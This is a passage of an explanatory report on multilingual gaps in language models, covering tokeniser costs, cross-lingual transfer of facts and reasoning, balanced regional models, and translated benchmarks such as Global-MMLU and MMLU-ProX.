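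In controlled experiments reviewed by Shani and colleagues, adding related languages to the training data improved performance in low-resource languages but could worsen it in high-resource ones. *ATLAS* found that multilingual training increased the computation needed to reach a given loss, most of all in English. Pairs of languages that interfere with each other in small models interfere less in large ones, and adding parameters offsets the curse of multilinguality more than adding text does. This may be one reason why the gap between languages is often smaller in the strongest models, and it suggests that people who depend on small, cheap models will see larger gaps.

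### How a shared vocabulary splits text

Languages also share a vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens that the tokeniser uses to split text. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes the usual way to build one, *byte-pair encoding*. A program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, and merges them into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full, which in current models means hundreds of thousands of tokens. English usually dominates the sample, so common English words soon become single tokens, while words in rarer scripts stay split into pieces. At worst, a word is split into single bytes, and each character in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, takes three.

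Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted the tokens in 2,009 professionally translated sentences. They included o200k_base, the newest public OpenAI tokeniser, which both GPT-4o and GPT-5 use, and a tokeniser from the Indian company Sarvam AI. The second column below gives the length of the average sentence in tokens, and the others give its length relative to English:

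| Language | Tokens per sentence, GPT-5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hindi | 41 | 1.57 | 4.78 | 1.31 |
| Gujarati | 47 | 1.79 | 7.67 | 1.49 |
| Tamil | 52 | 1.98 | 7.63 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 131 | 5.01 | 12.48 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 358 | 13.72 | 12.76 | 1.81 |

The difference in token counts may not show up in short everyday sentences. A Marathi sentence about going to the market today takes only six tokens, but over the full set Marathi needs 82% more tokens than English.

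OpenAI doubled its vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to 200,000 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This removed most of the extra tokens that Hindi and Tamil needed compared with English, but none of the extra tokens for Santali. The contents of the vocabulary matter at least as much as its size. An older Sarvam tokeniser with a vocabulary of only 68,000 uses 1.16 times as many tokens for Tamil as for English, but 7.4 times as many for Urdu, whose Arabic script it hardly covers. Mizo needs about twice as many tokens as English on every tokeniser in the comparison, even though it uses the Latin alphabet.

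*The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) reports that in 2023 Petrov and colleagues found the same content could take 2 to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, and Ahia and colleagues found tenfold differences in price. Newer tokenisers have helped the larger languages a great deal, but the worst cases are still close to the 2023 maximum.

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-support chatbot handling 100,000 conversations a month on GPT-4o would cost the equivalent of $600 in English, about $1,090 in Marathi and $3,000 in Odia. But the choice of model can affect the price more than the language does. The Odia chatbot would cost about $54 on Sarvam's 105B model. The estimates use list prices and assumed conversation lengths, and a long set of English instructions in every request would shrink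 the differences between languages.

**Context length and speed.** A model can take in only a fixed number of tokens at once, so a language that needs more tokens leaves less room for documents and earlier conversation. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 Python debugging exercises into Bengali and found that 128,000 tokens of Bengali, GPT-4o's limit, held only as much content as 82,000 tokens of English. Answers that need more tokens also take proportionally longer to generate.

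The losses are greater in some African languages. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that GPT-5's tokeniser needs 1.35 times as many tokens per word for Hausa as for English, 1.85 times for Yoruba and 7.36 times for Amharic, so 128,000 tokens hold about 105,000 English words but only 14,000 Amharic ones. Somide treats these ratios as the extra tokens needed to express the same meaning, which probably overstates the gap for Amharic, because it often expresses in one word what English says in several. Google's Gemma 4 tokeniser lowers the Amharic ratio to 2.47, but for N'Ko, a West African script, the ratio stays close to 9 with all four tokenisers in Somide's cost comparison.

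The evidence that splitting words into more tokens lowers accuracy is weaker. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared the number of tokens per word with the accuracy of ten models in 16 African languages. Accuracy was lower where words took more tokens, by up to 18.5 percentage points for each additional token per word, but the association was statistically significant in only about half of the combinations of model and subject. It may also not be causal. A tokeniser splits a language's words into many pieces when its training data included little text in that language, and the model's training data usually includes little of it too, which could explain part of the lower accuracy.

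### Inherent difficulty or design choices

One way to separate these causes is to compare languages using the same amount of text. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) did this for two types of language. *Agglutinative* languages, such as Turkish, build long words from parts that each have one meaning, such as a plural ending followed by a case ending. In *fusional* languages, such as English, one ending tends to combine several meanings. Among 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages with matching numbers of tokens, those for fusional languages predicted text better. The gap remained when Arnett and Bergen accounted for language family.

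They then tested three explanations. The first was that tokenisers cut agglutinative words in the wrong places. Tokenisers cut these words in the right place more often than fusional words (66% of the time, compared with 53%), and correct cuts were not associated with better predictions. The second was that agglutinative text takes more tokens. It took only 3.5% more on average, and the extra tokens did not predict quality either.

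The best-supported explanation for the gap between agglutinative and fusional languages was unequal amounts of content, since some languages need more bytes than others for the same text (a ratio known as the *byte premium*). Arnett and Bergen examined a similar set of models whose developers had given languages with a high premium proportionally more bytes. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, averaged 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

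Most of Turkish's apparent difficulty seems to have come from a shortage of content in the Turkish training data. The parallel curves for six languages in *ATLAS* suggest the same. Arnett and Bergen's conclusion that the gap goes away is a little too strong, because 143.6 is still 8% higher than 132.6 and a nonsignificant difference does not prove that two groups are equal.

However, the experiment's result on token counts does not show that shared vocabularies are harmless. Every language in the experiment had its own tokeniser, so none was split as badly as Odia or Santali is on GPT-5's tokeniser. The average difference in token counts was 3.5%, so the experiment could not have detected harm from a fivefold difference.

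Shani and colleagues conclude that developers should balance languages by content instead of by tokens. The sampling formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose a tokeniser splits Odia into five times as many tokens as it should. The Odia corpus then looks five times as large, and at power 0.3 its share of the training tokens rises by a factor of about 1.6. But each token carries only a fifth of the content, so the model reads about a third of the Odia text it would have read with a good tokeniser. Part of the benefit that this sampling is meant to give small languages therefore goes to languages that the tokeniser handles well.

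Some of the remaining difference between languages comes from writing habits, which developers don't control. Shani and colleagues note that Arabic and Hebrew writers usually leave out vowel marks but sometimes include them, and that many South Asians type their languages in both the native script and Latin letters. The same word then appears in several forms, each of which is less frequent in the training data. Models that process bytes or characters without a tokeniser would avoid some of the splitting, but they have to process longer sequences and would still have to learn each spelling separately.

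### Balanced and regional models

If design choices cause much of the gap, better choices should narrow it. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes Cohere's attempt to do this in a 3.35-billion-parameter model that covers 70 languages. The team built the tokeniser from a sample that weighted each language by its amount of text and by its group, meaning the languages that share its family and script. This kept languages with a lot of text from filling the 262,000-token vocabulary, and the tokeniser splits Khmer, Telugu, Gujarati and the Amharic script into fewer pieces than the tokenisers of similar models do. The team balanced the pretraining text in a similar way. For post-training, they translated examples into the languages that lacked them, and used larger models to make some prompts sound more natural and to write new answers.

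They compared the general version, Tiny Aya Global, with models of similar size from Google (Gemma) and Alibaba (Qwen). Standard deviations across languages are in brackets, and a lower one means more even quality:

| Model | Knowledge, 42 languages | Open-ended answers, 66 languages | Mathematics, 35 languages | Mathematics, African languages only | Translation from English, 66 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
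| Tiny Aya Global | 44.9 (7.3) | 86.9 (6.2) | 52.8 (11.7) | 39.2 | 43.5 (14.0) |
| Gemma3-4B | 45.3 (6.6) | 77.6 (24.9) | 55.4 (26.5) | 17.6 | 38.9 (20.0) |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.3 (11.9) | 67.3 (30.2) | 60.9 (33.6) | 6.25 | 30.5 (19.5) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 54.8 (10.3) | 81.1 (18.3) | 62.5 (26.7) | 20.9 | 36.1 (19.4) |

Balancing made the model more even across languages. Tiny Aya is more than twice as accurate as Gemma at mathematics in African languages, and its scores on open-ended answers vary far less between languages. It also translates better on average, although it does worse than Gemma on several large European languages.

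It did not make Tiny Aya more knowledgeable. The model has the lowest knowledge score of the four. It also has the lowest mathematics average, because the others do so much better in large languages. The amount of training may explain part of these low scores. Cohere trained Tiny Aya on 6 trillion tokens and Google trained Gemma3-4B on 4 trillion, and the two have nearly the same knowledge score, whereas Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3. This would fit Takase and Honda's observation that scores on translated tests rise with total training in any language. But the models differ in many other ways, so four scores can't show whether the amount of training is responsible.

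Some of the comparison probably favours Tiny Aya. Salamanca and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1, to grade the open-ended answers, partly for fluency, and they translated many of the test questions with the same systems that had translated the training examples. The mathematics results for African languages are more convincing because native speakers checked the translated questions and each question has a definite answer. Qwen's score on those questions rose from 6.25% to 20.9% in one generation, as Alibaba extended its coverage from 119 languages to 201. A developer of general-purpose models can evidently close part of the gap too, once it includes the languages.

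Cohere also made three regional versions. Salamanca and colleagues trained copies of the base model on regional mixtures of examples, then merged the parameters of each copy with those of the global model. On a scale that measures overlap with a reference translation, the regional versions beat the global one by 5.5 points in South Asian languages and 1.7 in African ones. Most other results barely changed, but quality in African languages fell significantly in the two versions whose regional training had left them out. Specialisation therefore seems to help mainly with writing the region's languages, and it can considerably reduce quality in languages outside the region.

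The model is small enough to run on a phone after compression, which stores its parameters less precisely. The compression method that Salamanca and colleagues prefer lowers the quality of open-ended answers by 1.4 points on average, and the loss tends to be larger in languages with less text on the web. Those are often the languages whose speakers would gain most from a model that works offline.

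Other regional projects differ in whether they build on an existing model. SEA-LION, for 11 Southeast Asian languages, continues the training of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with 200 billion tokens. EuroLLM-9B, for 35 mostly European languages, was trained from scratch on more than 4 trillion. *ATLAS* offers a rule for choosing between the two approaches when the goal is a single language. At 2 billion parameters, continuing from a multilingual model gives better results until training reaches between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. After that, a model trained from scratch does better. French has enough text to reach that point. For Swahili, even 144 billion tokens would require about 187 passes through the whole corpus, so developers have little choice but to build on a model already trained on other languages.

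## What carries over from one language to another

Training a model on English and other large languages can improve its fluency, reasoning and knowledge of particular facts in Tamil or Swahili. The transfer scores in *ATLAS* do not separate these three effects.

The parent in Salem may need all three abilities from a chatbot. It has to write correct Tamil. If the parent says that the child needs 120 mg and that the label reads 150 mg per ml, it also has to divide 120 by 150 and answer 0.8 ml. If the parent gives only a brand name, it has to recall how strong that brand's drops are. In current models, writing and arithmetic carry over between languages fairly well, but recall of facts carries over much less.

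### Fluency and reasoning

In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) tested eight models in English, Kazakh (about 19 million speakers) and Mongolian (about 6 million). The 50 questions were split evenly among general facts, reasoning, technical subjects, Kazakh culture and Mongolian culture. Another language model graded every answer for accuracy, fluency and completeness. On average, the models earned 90.7% of the points in English, 76.9% in Kazakh and 74.0% in Mongolian.

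More than half of each gap comes from one model, Cohere's Aya Expanse, which scored 82.3% in English, 15.7% in Kazakh and 4.7% in Mongolian. Without it, the gaps shrink to about 6.3 and 8.0 points. When asked for Kazakh, Aya Expanse often wrote Kyrgyz, a closely related language. Cohere's list of 23 languages for the model includes neither Kazakh nor Mongolian. Beibitkhan describes it as a model for more than 100 languages, but that was an earlier Aya model.

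The grader judged the other seven models' Mongolian almost faultless. Aya Expanse's low total means it earned at most 14% of the fluency points, so the others averaged about 98% or more. Most of their 8-point loss was therefore in accuracy and completeness, and someone who judged the answers by the quality of the Mongolian would hardly have noticed it.

Reasoning now transfers about as well as fluency, at least in school mathematics. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 250 word problems in English and ten other languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. They used a corrected version of the test because translation errors in the original had distorted the gaps between languages. Gemini 3 Flash solved 99.3% of the problems in the ten other languages, 0.4 points less than in English. The smallest model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters,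 solved 25.9%, which was 24.7 points less than in English.

A word problem in Tamil contains all the information needed to solve it. The model only has to understand the sentence and apply a procedure, such as division, that appears in many documents and that it may have learned mostly from English. But it can't calculate the strength of a particular brand of drops. It must have stored that fact and be able to retrieve it when asked in Tamil.

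### What researchers see inside models

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which revises a long list of numbers representing the text so far. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues examined these numbers in Llama 2 during small tasks, such as translating a French word into Chinese. At each layer, they computed which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. This was often the English word in the middle layers and became the Chinese word only near the last layer.

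The method cannot establish that the model translates everything into English. It can only express the middle layers in words from the model's vocabulary, and a concept that belongs to no particular language would probably also show up as an English word, because English dominates the training data.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced the computation in more detail. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same internal features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features tracked the language of the question and steered the model towards "large" or its French or Chinese equivalent. When the researchers replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave a synonym instead in every language. This is stronger evidence than reading off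 words, because changing the feature changed the model's answers. But the tracing relies on a simplified copy of the model, covers one short prompt at a time and captures only part of the computation.

Shared concepts in the middle layers help explain why models can do division in Tamil, but a model can still fail to connect a Tamil question to the right concept or to express the answer correctly in Tamil. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that found errors at both steps. In one study, models reached an answer in an English-like middle stage and then mistranslated it into the output language. Another study also found errors in how models processed the question.

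Most of these methods require access to a model's internal numbers, so outsiders cannot use them on closed models such as Claude or Gemini. Researchers have to find out how often facts carry over in those models by asking the same questions in different languages and comparing the answers.

### Facts recorded in only one language

If a model answers the same question correctly in German and Japanese, its training data may have contained the fact in both languages. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tried to rule this out by drawing its questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. One example is Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt in German and had an article only in the German Wikipedia. A language model generated the questions, and human annotators checked them, removed those about general knowledge and corrected the translations. The final dataset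 has 384 questions, each in 12 languages, for a total of 4,608.

The main score is the percentage of these 4,608 that a model answers correctly both in the language tested and in the original language of the article. The *transfer score* leaves out facts that the model does not know in the original language:

$$\text{transfer score} = \frac{\text{answers correct in both languages}}{\text{answers correct in the original language}}$$

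In early 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, had a main score of 41.6% and a transfer score of 65.0%. Transfer was much better between languages that share a script. Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet but is unrelated to the European languages in the test, did as well as they did. Transfer was also better from Hindi (78.6%) than into it (59.6%).

Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help:

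| Help given with the question | Main score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5 |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3 |
| The name of the original language | 41.4 |
| The title of the original article | 47.4 |
| The text of the article, in the original language | 94.3 |

The model could almost always answer a Korean question about a Hebrew paragraph it was given, but it could not reliably recall the same fact from memory. Giving it the title helped, even though the title did not contain the answer, so the model had stored some of the facts it had failed to recall.

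The test is valid only if facts missing from a language's Wikipedia are also rare in that language's training text. A model could instead have learned such a fact from a fan site in that language, and its answer would be wrongly counted as transfer. A second version, with 964 questions from popular articles, gave similar results, which is mildly reassuring. A larger limitation is that all 12 languages have a fair amount of text, so the test gives no figures for a language like Amharic or Odia.

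### Scores from 2026

Bajpai and colleagues repeated the test in June 2026 and pointed out a flaw in the transfer score. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on half of its attempts in every language. Its accuracy doesn't depend on the language, but when it is right in German, it will be right in French only half the time, so its transfer score on that question is 50%. A model that knows more will get a higher score even if it is no better at transfer.

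They therefore asked every question ten times in each language. For question *i*, let *s* be the share of correct answers in the original language and *t* the average share in the other languages. They fitted a straight line through zero, whose slope is

$$\hat{m} = \frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

They call this slope the Hardness Adjusted Transfer score. At a slope of 0.85, a model that answers a question correctly on eight of ten attempts in the original language answers it correctly on about 6.8 of ten in the others. The table gives slopes multiplied by 100 for *ECLeKTic*, for a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning in 29 languages, and for the school mathematics test. English is the original language in the last two.

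| Model | *ECLeKTic*: correct in other languages (%) | *ECLeKTic*: transfer score | Slope, *ECLeKTic* | Slope, academic questions | Slope, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 | 89.3 | 97.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1 | 70.0 | 74.7 | 85.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 | 90.6 | 97.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.6 | 55.3 | 68.6 | 84.7 | 98.4 |
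| Gemma 3 1B | 4.6 | 32.1 | 48.2 | 58.4 | 47.7 |

For all but the smallest of these models, mathematics transfers almost completely between languages, but isolated facts do not. GPT-OSS-120B has a higher slope on facts than either Claude model, but it answers far fewer questions correctly because it has learned fewer of the facts in any language. Users care about the first column, while the slope is more useful to developers because it suggests whether a model needs more knowledge or better access to the knowledge it has.

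Script still matters for facts, but not for mathematics. Averaged over all 20 models, the slope on *ECLeKTic* was 79.1 between languages that share a script and 61.7 between those that do not. In mathematics, the slopes were 89.6 and 89.1.

Bajpai and colleagues conclude that reasoning transfer has improved clearly over time while factual transfer has stalled. "Stalled" seems too strong, because in their simple comparison of models with training data from before and after January 2025, the median slope on *ECLeKTic* rose from 65 to 75. They acknowledge that some of the progress in reasoning may not be real, because newer models could have seen the test questions during training.

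### Asking local questions in two languages

*ECLeKTic* has only a few dozen questions per language. In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) cover 31 languages with 500 questions each. They took paragraphs from each language's most visited Wikipedia pages, dropped topics known all over the world, and had native speakers write questions about the rest. Human translators then translated the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions from those languages into English.

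Gemini 2.0 Flash did best of the 11 models, averaging 34.4%, with almost 35 points between its best and worst languages. Answers had to match an accepted answer word for word, which lowers the scores of models that phrase things differently. These results date from April 2025, so current models would probably do better.

For most languages, models did worse on the English versions of the questions, even though they are usually strongest in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 6.1 points higher on average when a question was in the language of the place it was about, and GPT-4o scored 3.1 points higher. For some South Asian languages, the models did better in English. By average score, Bengali ranked 26th when the questions were in Bengali and 4th when the same questions were in English. The models evidently knew many of these facts but had trouble understanding the questions or giving the answers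 in Bengali.

A model can have similar average accuracy in two languages but answer different questions correctly in each. Hupkes and Bogoychev took all the questions that a model answered correctly in the local language, in English or in both, and calculated the share that it answered correctly in both. The best models reached 46%. At that share, a model that gets 34% of questions right in each language would be right in both on about 21% of all questions and in only one on about 25%. If its accuracy on a question in one language were unrelated to its accuracy in the other, the share would be about 20% instead of 46%. Much of these models' knowledge is therefore shared between languages, but a bilingual user could often get a correct answer by switching languages.

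A test translated from English can be misleading. Scores on translated English questions differed from scores on local questions by up to 22 points in individual languages, although the ranking of the models stayed the same.

### Why a stored fact fails to come out

Piratla and colleagues argue that when a model learns a fact in one language and gets it wrong in another, it usually still has access to the fact in the second language. In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answers in Hindi that Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation, was founded in 1992, but often gets the year wrong in Hebrew. Its Hebrew answers scatter around 1992, whereas they would be guesses from anywhere in history if it had no access to the fact in Hebrew.

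To see how common this is, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question in each language and compared the averages. If a model is merely less certain in Hebrew, the errors should cancel out and the average Hebrew answer should approach the Hindi one. If the model cannot access the fact in Hebrew, averaging will not help. The averages became practically indistinguishable for about 90% of the questions in *ECLeKTic* and about 95% of those in a multiple-choice test that mixes languages within a question.

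The theory also predicts that the gap should close when a model has very high confidence in the fact in the original language, and it did. This fits the role of frequency in training. A fact that appeared often in training carries over to another language, while one that the model learned only weakly in Hindi becomes unreliable in Hebrew.

The 90% figure is probably too high, because Piratla and colleagues compared free-text answers using numerical summaries of meaning, in which a wrong name may lie close to the right one. They also limit their conclusion to languages that are well represented in training. In a language that isn't, such as Tigrinya, a fact could well be inaccessible.

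Names seem to be the weak point. When the researchers left the names in a translated question in their original form, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60 to 70% of the accuracy they had lost. For the same reason, a parent asking a question in Tamil might get a better answer by typing a medicine's name as it is printed on the bottle. Yet a model does not need training data that contains the name in every script. Gemini correctly answered a question about the Indian hill Pavagadh in almost every language, though the name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean. Across *ECLeKTic*, the number of languages in which a name appears did not predict the number in which models answered correctly, and Piratla and colleagues have no explanation for this.

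### Working through English

A common remedy is to have the model translate the question into English before answering it. Piratla and colleagues tried this on *ECLeKTic*, and also tried adding translations of the question into five other languages. The scores are the percentage of answers correct in both the original and the tested language:

| Model | Question alone | Translated into English first | With five added translations |
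|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2 | 41.9 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3 | 54.7 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 27.9 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7 | 36.2 | 35.7 |

Adding an English translation of the question helped DeepSeek a great deal, the Gemini models slightly and the GPT models not at all. Adding translations in several languages helped every model. This fits the idea that the main problem is scattered answers, because each translation gives the model another chance to recall the fact. But the translations came from the test itself, where humans had checked them, and a Tamil speaker asking their own question would not have these translations.

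Beibitkhan tested a similar method, in which the model translates the question into English, answers it in English and translates the answer back. On average across all eight models, this added only 0.4 points in Kazakh and 0.6 in Mongolian. The two Chinese models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, gained 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian. Five models trained mainly on English, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, lost about a point in each language. Beibitkhan suggests that these models already use English internally, so an explicit translation adds nothing.

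That may be right, but 50 questions are too few to establish it. The two Chinese models gave 100 Mongolian answers between them, worth up to 600 points, so the gain of 4.3% is about 26 points. Changing 13 answers from inaccurate to accurate would be enough to produce it. A model that would get 90% of all such questions right could easily score anywhere from 82% to 98% on a sample of 50. The 2,000 responses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from putting the same 50 questions to eight models in five ways. The gaps between languages are somewhat more reliable, since every language had the same questions. But with only ten questions per subject, the study provides little evidence on whether factual recall suffers more than reasoning.

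Translating questions can also reduce accuracy, which neither table shows. In *MultiLoKo*, models scored lower for most languages when local questions were asked in English. Translating a Tamil question about a local clinic, for example, could remove the words that would lead a model to the right fact.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer do much of it in English. Bajpai and colleagues examined this hidden text, usually called *thinking*, in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Between 95% and 99.9% of it was in English, even when *ECLeKTic* questions were in the language of the source article. The models did not appear to translate the whole question first.

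Thinking before answering helps models use knowledge across languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 44.5% of *ECLeKTic* questions correctly outside the original language with thinking and 29.4% without it. In the original language the difference was smaller, about 51% compared with 43%. The improvement may not come from thinking in English, since thinking also lets a model recall several candidate answers and choose between them. Only a comparison with equally long thinking in Hindi or Japanese could settle that. The models' thinking was also 14 to 19% longer when an *ECLeKTic* question was not in its original language, which costs more for users who pay by the token.

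### Whether search removes the problem

Bajpai and colleagues think recall without search has limited practical importance, because a chatbot can look things up. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 94.3% when given the article, which supports their view. But a search often returns several documents in different languages, and these sometimes contradict each other.

*Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tests how models answer when a fact appears in another language's Wikipedia article but not in the English one. It has about 12,000 pairs of questions and answers, based on facts that editors had added to the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali edition. Each model received both articles and was asked the same question once in English and once in the other language. The researchers used only facts more recent than the model's training data, and dropped questions that it could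 answer without the articles.

When the English article merely lacked the fact, the language of the question made little difference to the five closed models (including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3), which found the fact in the other article. But three small open models were 12 to 18 points less accurate when the question was in English.

Ki and colleagues then inserted a conflicting version of the fact into the English article. For example, the Japanese article on the cartoon character Cinnamoroll says its YouTube channel launched on 3 March 2023, while the altered English article says 7 April. Models now mostly followed the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the original fact 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in the language of the unaltered article than when it was in English.

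The effect also appeared when the researchers added four documents from a web search to 100 of the questions. GPT-5.5 gave the original fact 84.9% of the time when asked in the language of the article that contained it, and 16.8% of the time when asked in English. The preference reversed when the researchers put the original fact in the English article and the false one in the other, and it almost disappeared when both articles had the same fact.

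They tested four possible causes on the three small open models:

| Possible cause | Test | Significant results in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| In training text, questions and their answers are mostly in the same language | Is a given answer more probable when question and document share a language? | 5 of 30 |
| A question's internal representation is closer to documents in its own language | Do models cite the document in the question's language more often when it is closer? | 5 of 30 |
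| Models respond to the length or position of a document | Is either related to the size of the preference? | No consistent relation |
| Questions about local culture suit the local document | Is the preference different for questions about local culture? | 0 of 15 |

Ki and colleagues conclude that none of the four causes explains the preference. The evidence against length, position and local culture is fairly consistent. The first two causes may still contribute a little, because chance alone would produce fewer than five significant results in the predicted direction. The tests also seem too small to detect moderate effects. In Korean, even a 26-point difference in one model's preference between cultural and other questions was not statistically significant. Nobody has tested these causes on the large closed models.

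They also searched the three open models for *attention heads*, components that control which parts of the text a model draws on, and found some that seemed to favour the language of the question. Most of the strongest were in the early and middle layers. Switching off eight of them reduced the preference by about 5 points on average, from roughly 60, while switching off eight random heads reduced it by 1 or 2. These heads contribute to the preference, but most of it must come from elsewhere in the model.

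Additional training worked far better and brought the preference below 5 points in all three models, but it may not have taught them to weigh the evidence. In the training examples the original fact was always in the non-English article, so a model could do well by always favoring that article. The researchers repeated the experiment with the roles reversed, but a similar shortcut remained because the original fact was then always in the English article.

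A chatbot is sometimes right to prefer sources in the user's language. If a Tamil page describes the bottles sold in Salem and an English page describes those sold in Manchester, the chatbot should follow the Tamil page. But much of the web text in small languages is poor machine translation, and a model that favors a page because of its language will repeat the translation errors. Ki and colleagues argue that when nothing shows which source is right, a model should tell the user that the sources conflict.

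## What multilingual benchmarks show

Most comparisons between languages use a *translated benchmark*, a test written in one language, usually English, and translated into others. The questions, answer options and correct answers stay the same, so each version should be equally hard. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in English and 80 in Swahili, the ten extra errors must come from the model's handling of Swahili or from a bad translation.

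Translating a benchmark doesn't change its locale. A question about American accounting rules is still about American rules in Swahili. A translated benchmark can therefore show whether a Swahili speaker gets the same answers as an English speaker, but not whether the model knows the rules in Kenya. Benchmarks that speakers of a language write about their own setting are better for testing local knowledge.

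### Global-MMLU and MMLU-ProX

Developers often translate MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an English exam with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) extended it to 42 languages in *Global MMLU*, but the translation quality varies. They first ran the whole exam through Google Translate. Paid professionals then corrected the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions, and volunteers corrected some of the questions in 11 more languages. For another 10, including Swahili and Yoruba, the team used a professional translation that OpenAI had released. The other 16 versions, including Hausa, Igbo and Somali, are uncorrected machine translations.

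Singh and colleagues also checked how much of the exam assumes Western knowledge. They took 50 questions from each subject and had at least three people judge whether each one required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. By majority vote, 28% did. Of the questions about a single region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Of those tied to one culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 1.1% African culture. In one subject, moral scenarios, the model has to judge by American moral standards. Medicine is much less affected, with 19 of 350 questions marked.

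Of the 14 models, an average of 5.7 per language ranked differently on the marked questions than on the full sample, compared with 3.4 on the unmarked questions. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that Western content distorts rankings. It probably does, but the comparison exaggerates the effect, because the unmarked questions make up 72% of the full sample and so were bound to produce a similar ranking.

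*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder exam in 29 languages, with 11,829 questions in each and up to ten answer options instead of four. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated the questions, criticised its own translations and revised them, and an OpenAI model then looked for serious discrepancies. Professional translators rated a sample from every subject in 15 of the languages, and only the Yoruba law questions scored badly enough to need retranslation.

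With ten options instead of four, guessing earns 10% rather than 25%, which leaves more room for differences between languages to show. These are the percentage scores of three leading models from early 2025. The figure in brackets is the model's *relative score*, which is its score in that language as a percentage of its English score.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B, thinking |
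|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.8 | 79.5 | 80.7 |
| Hindi | 74.5 (93) | 77.5 (97) | 78.7 (98) |
| Bengali | 72.2 (90) | 66.6 (84) | 77.8 (96) |
| Swahili | 71.9 (90) | 75.0 (94) | 70.8 (88) |
| Yoruba | 53.4 (67) | 57.0 (72) | 49.3 (61) |
| Wolof | 43.2 (54) | 58.6 (74) | 36.9 (46) |

The three models score within about a point of each other in English but almost 22 points apart in Wolof. Someone choosing between them by their English scores would not see this gap.

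Small models did far worse. InternLM3-8B scored 0.6% in both Wolof and Yoruba, which is so far below chance that it must usually have failed to answer in the required form. Larger models did much better in the weakest languages. Qwen3's score in Wolof rose from 5.6% with 4 billion parameters to 26.1% with 32 billion, while its score in English rose from 59.2% to 71.8%.

### Relative scores at the frontier

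The gap has since narrowed considerably. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives relative scores on Global-MMLU for the Claude models of late 2026. This is a selection from its 15 languages, in per cent:

| Model | Spanish | German | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
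| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

The strongest model now answers exam questions almost equally well in all of these languages. The language still makes a difference for Haiku, the small, cheap model that a company might well choose for a customer-service chatbot.

In Anthropic's table for 2025, the best models reached about 80% in Yoruba and the weakest reached 52.7%. The rise from 80% to 98.5% is not an exact measure of progress, because the test set changed between the two tables, but the change in questions seems unlikely to explain most of it.

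Relative scores make differences look smaller than they are for users, who notice errors. If a model's English score is *A* and its relative score in another language is *r*, both written as fractions, the model gets 1 − *rA* of the questions wrong in that language. Dividing this by the English error rate gives the *error ratio*:

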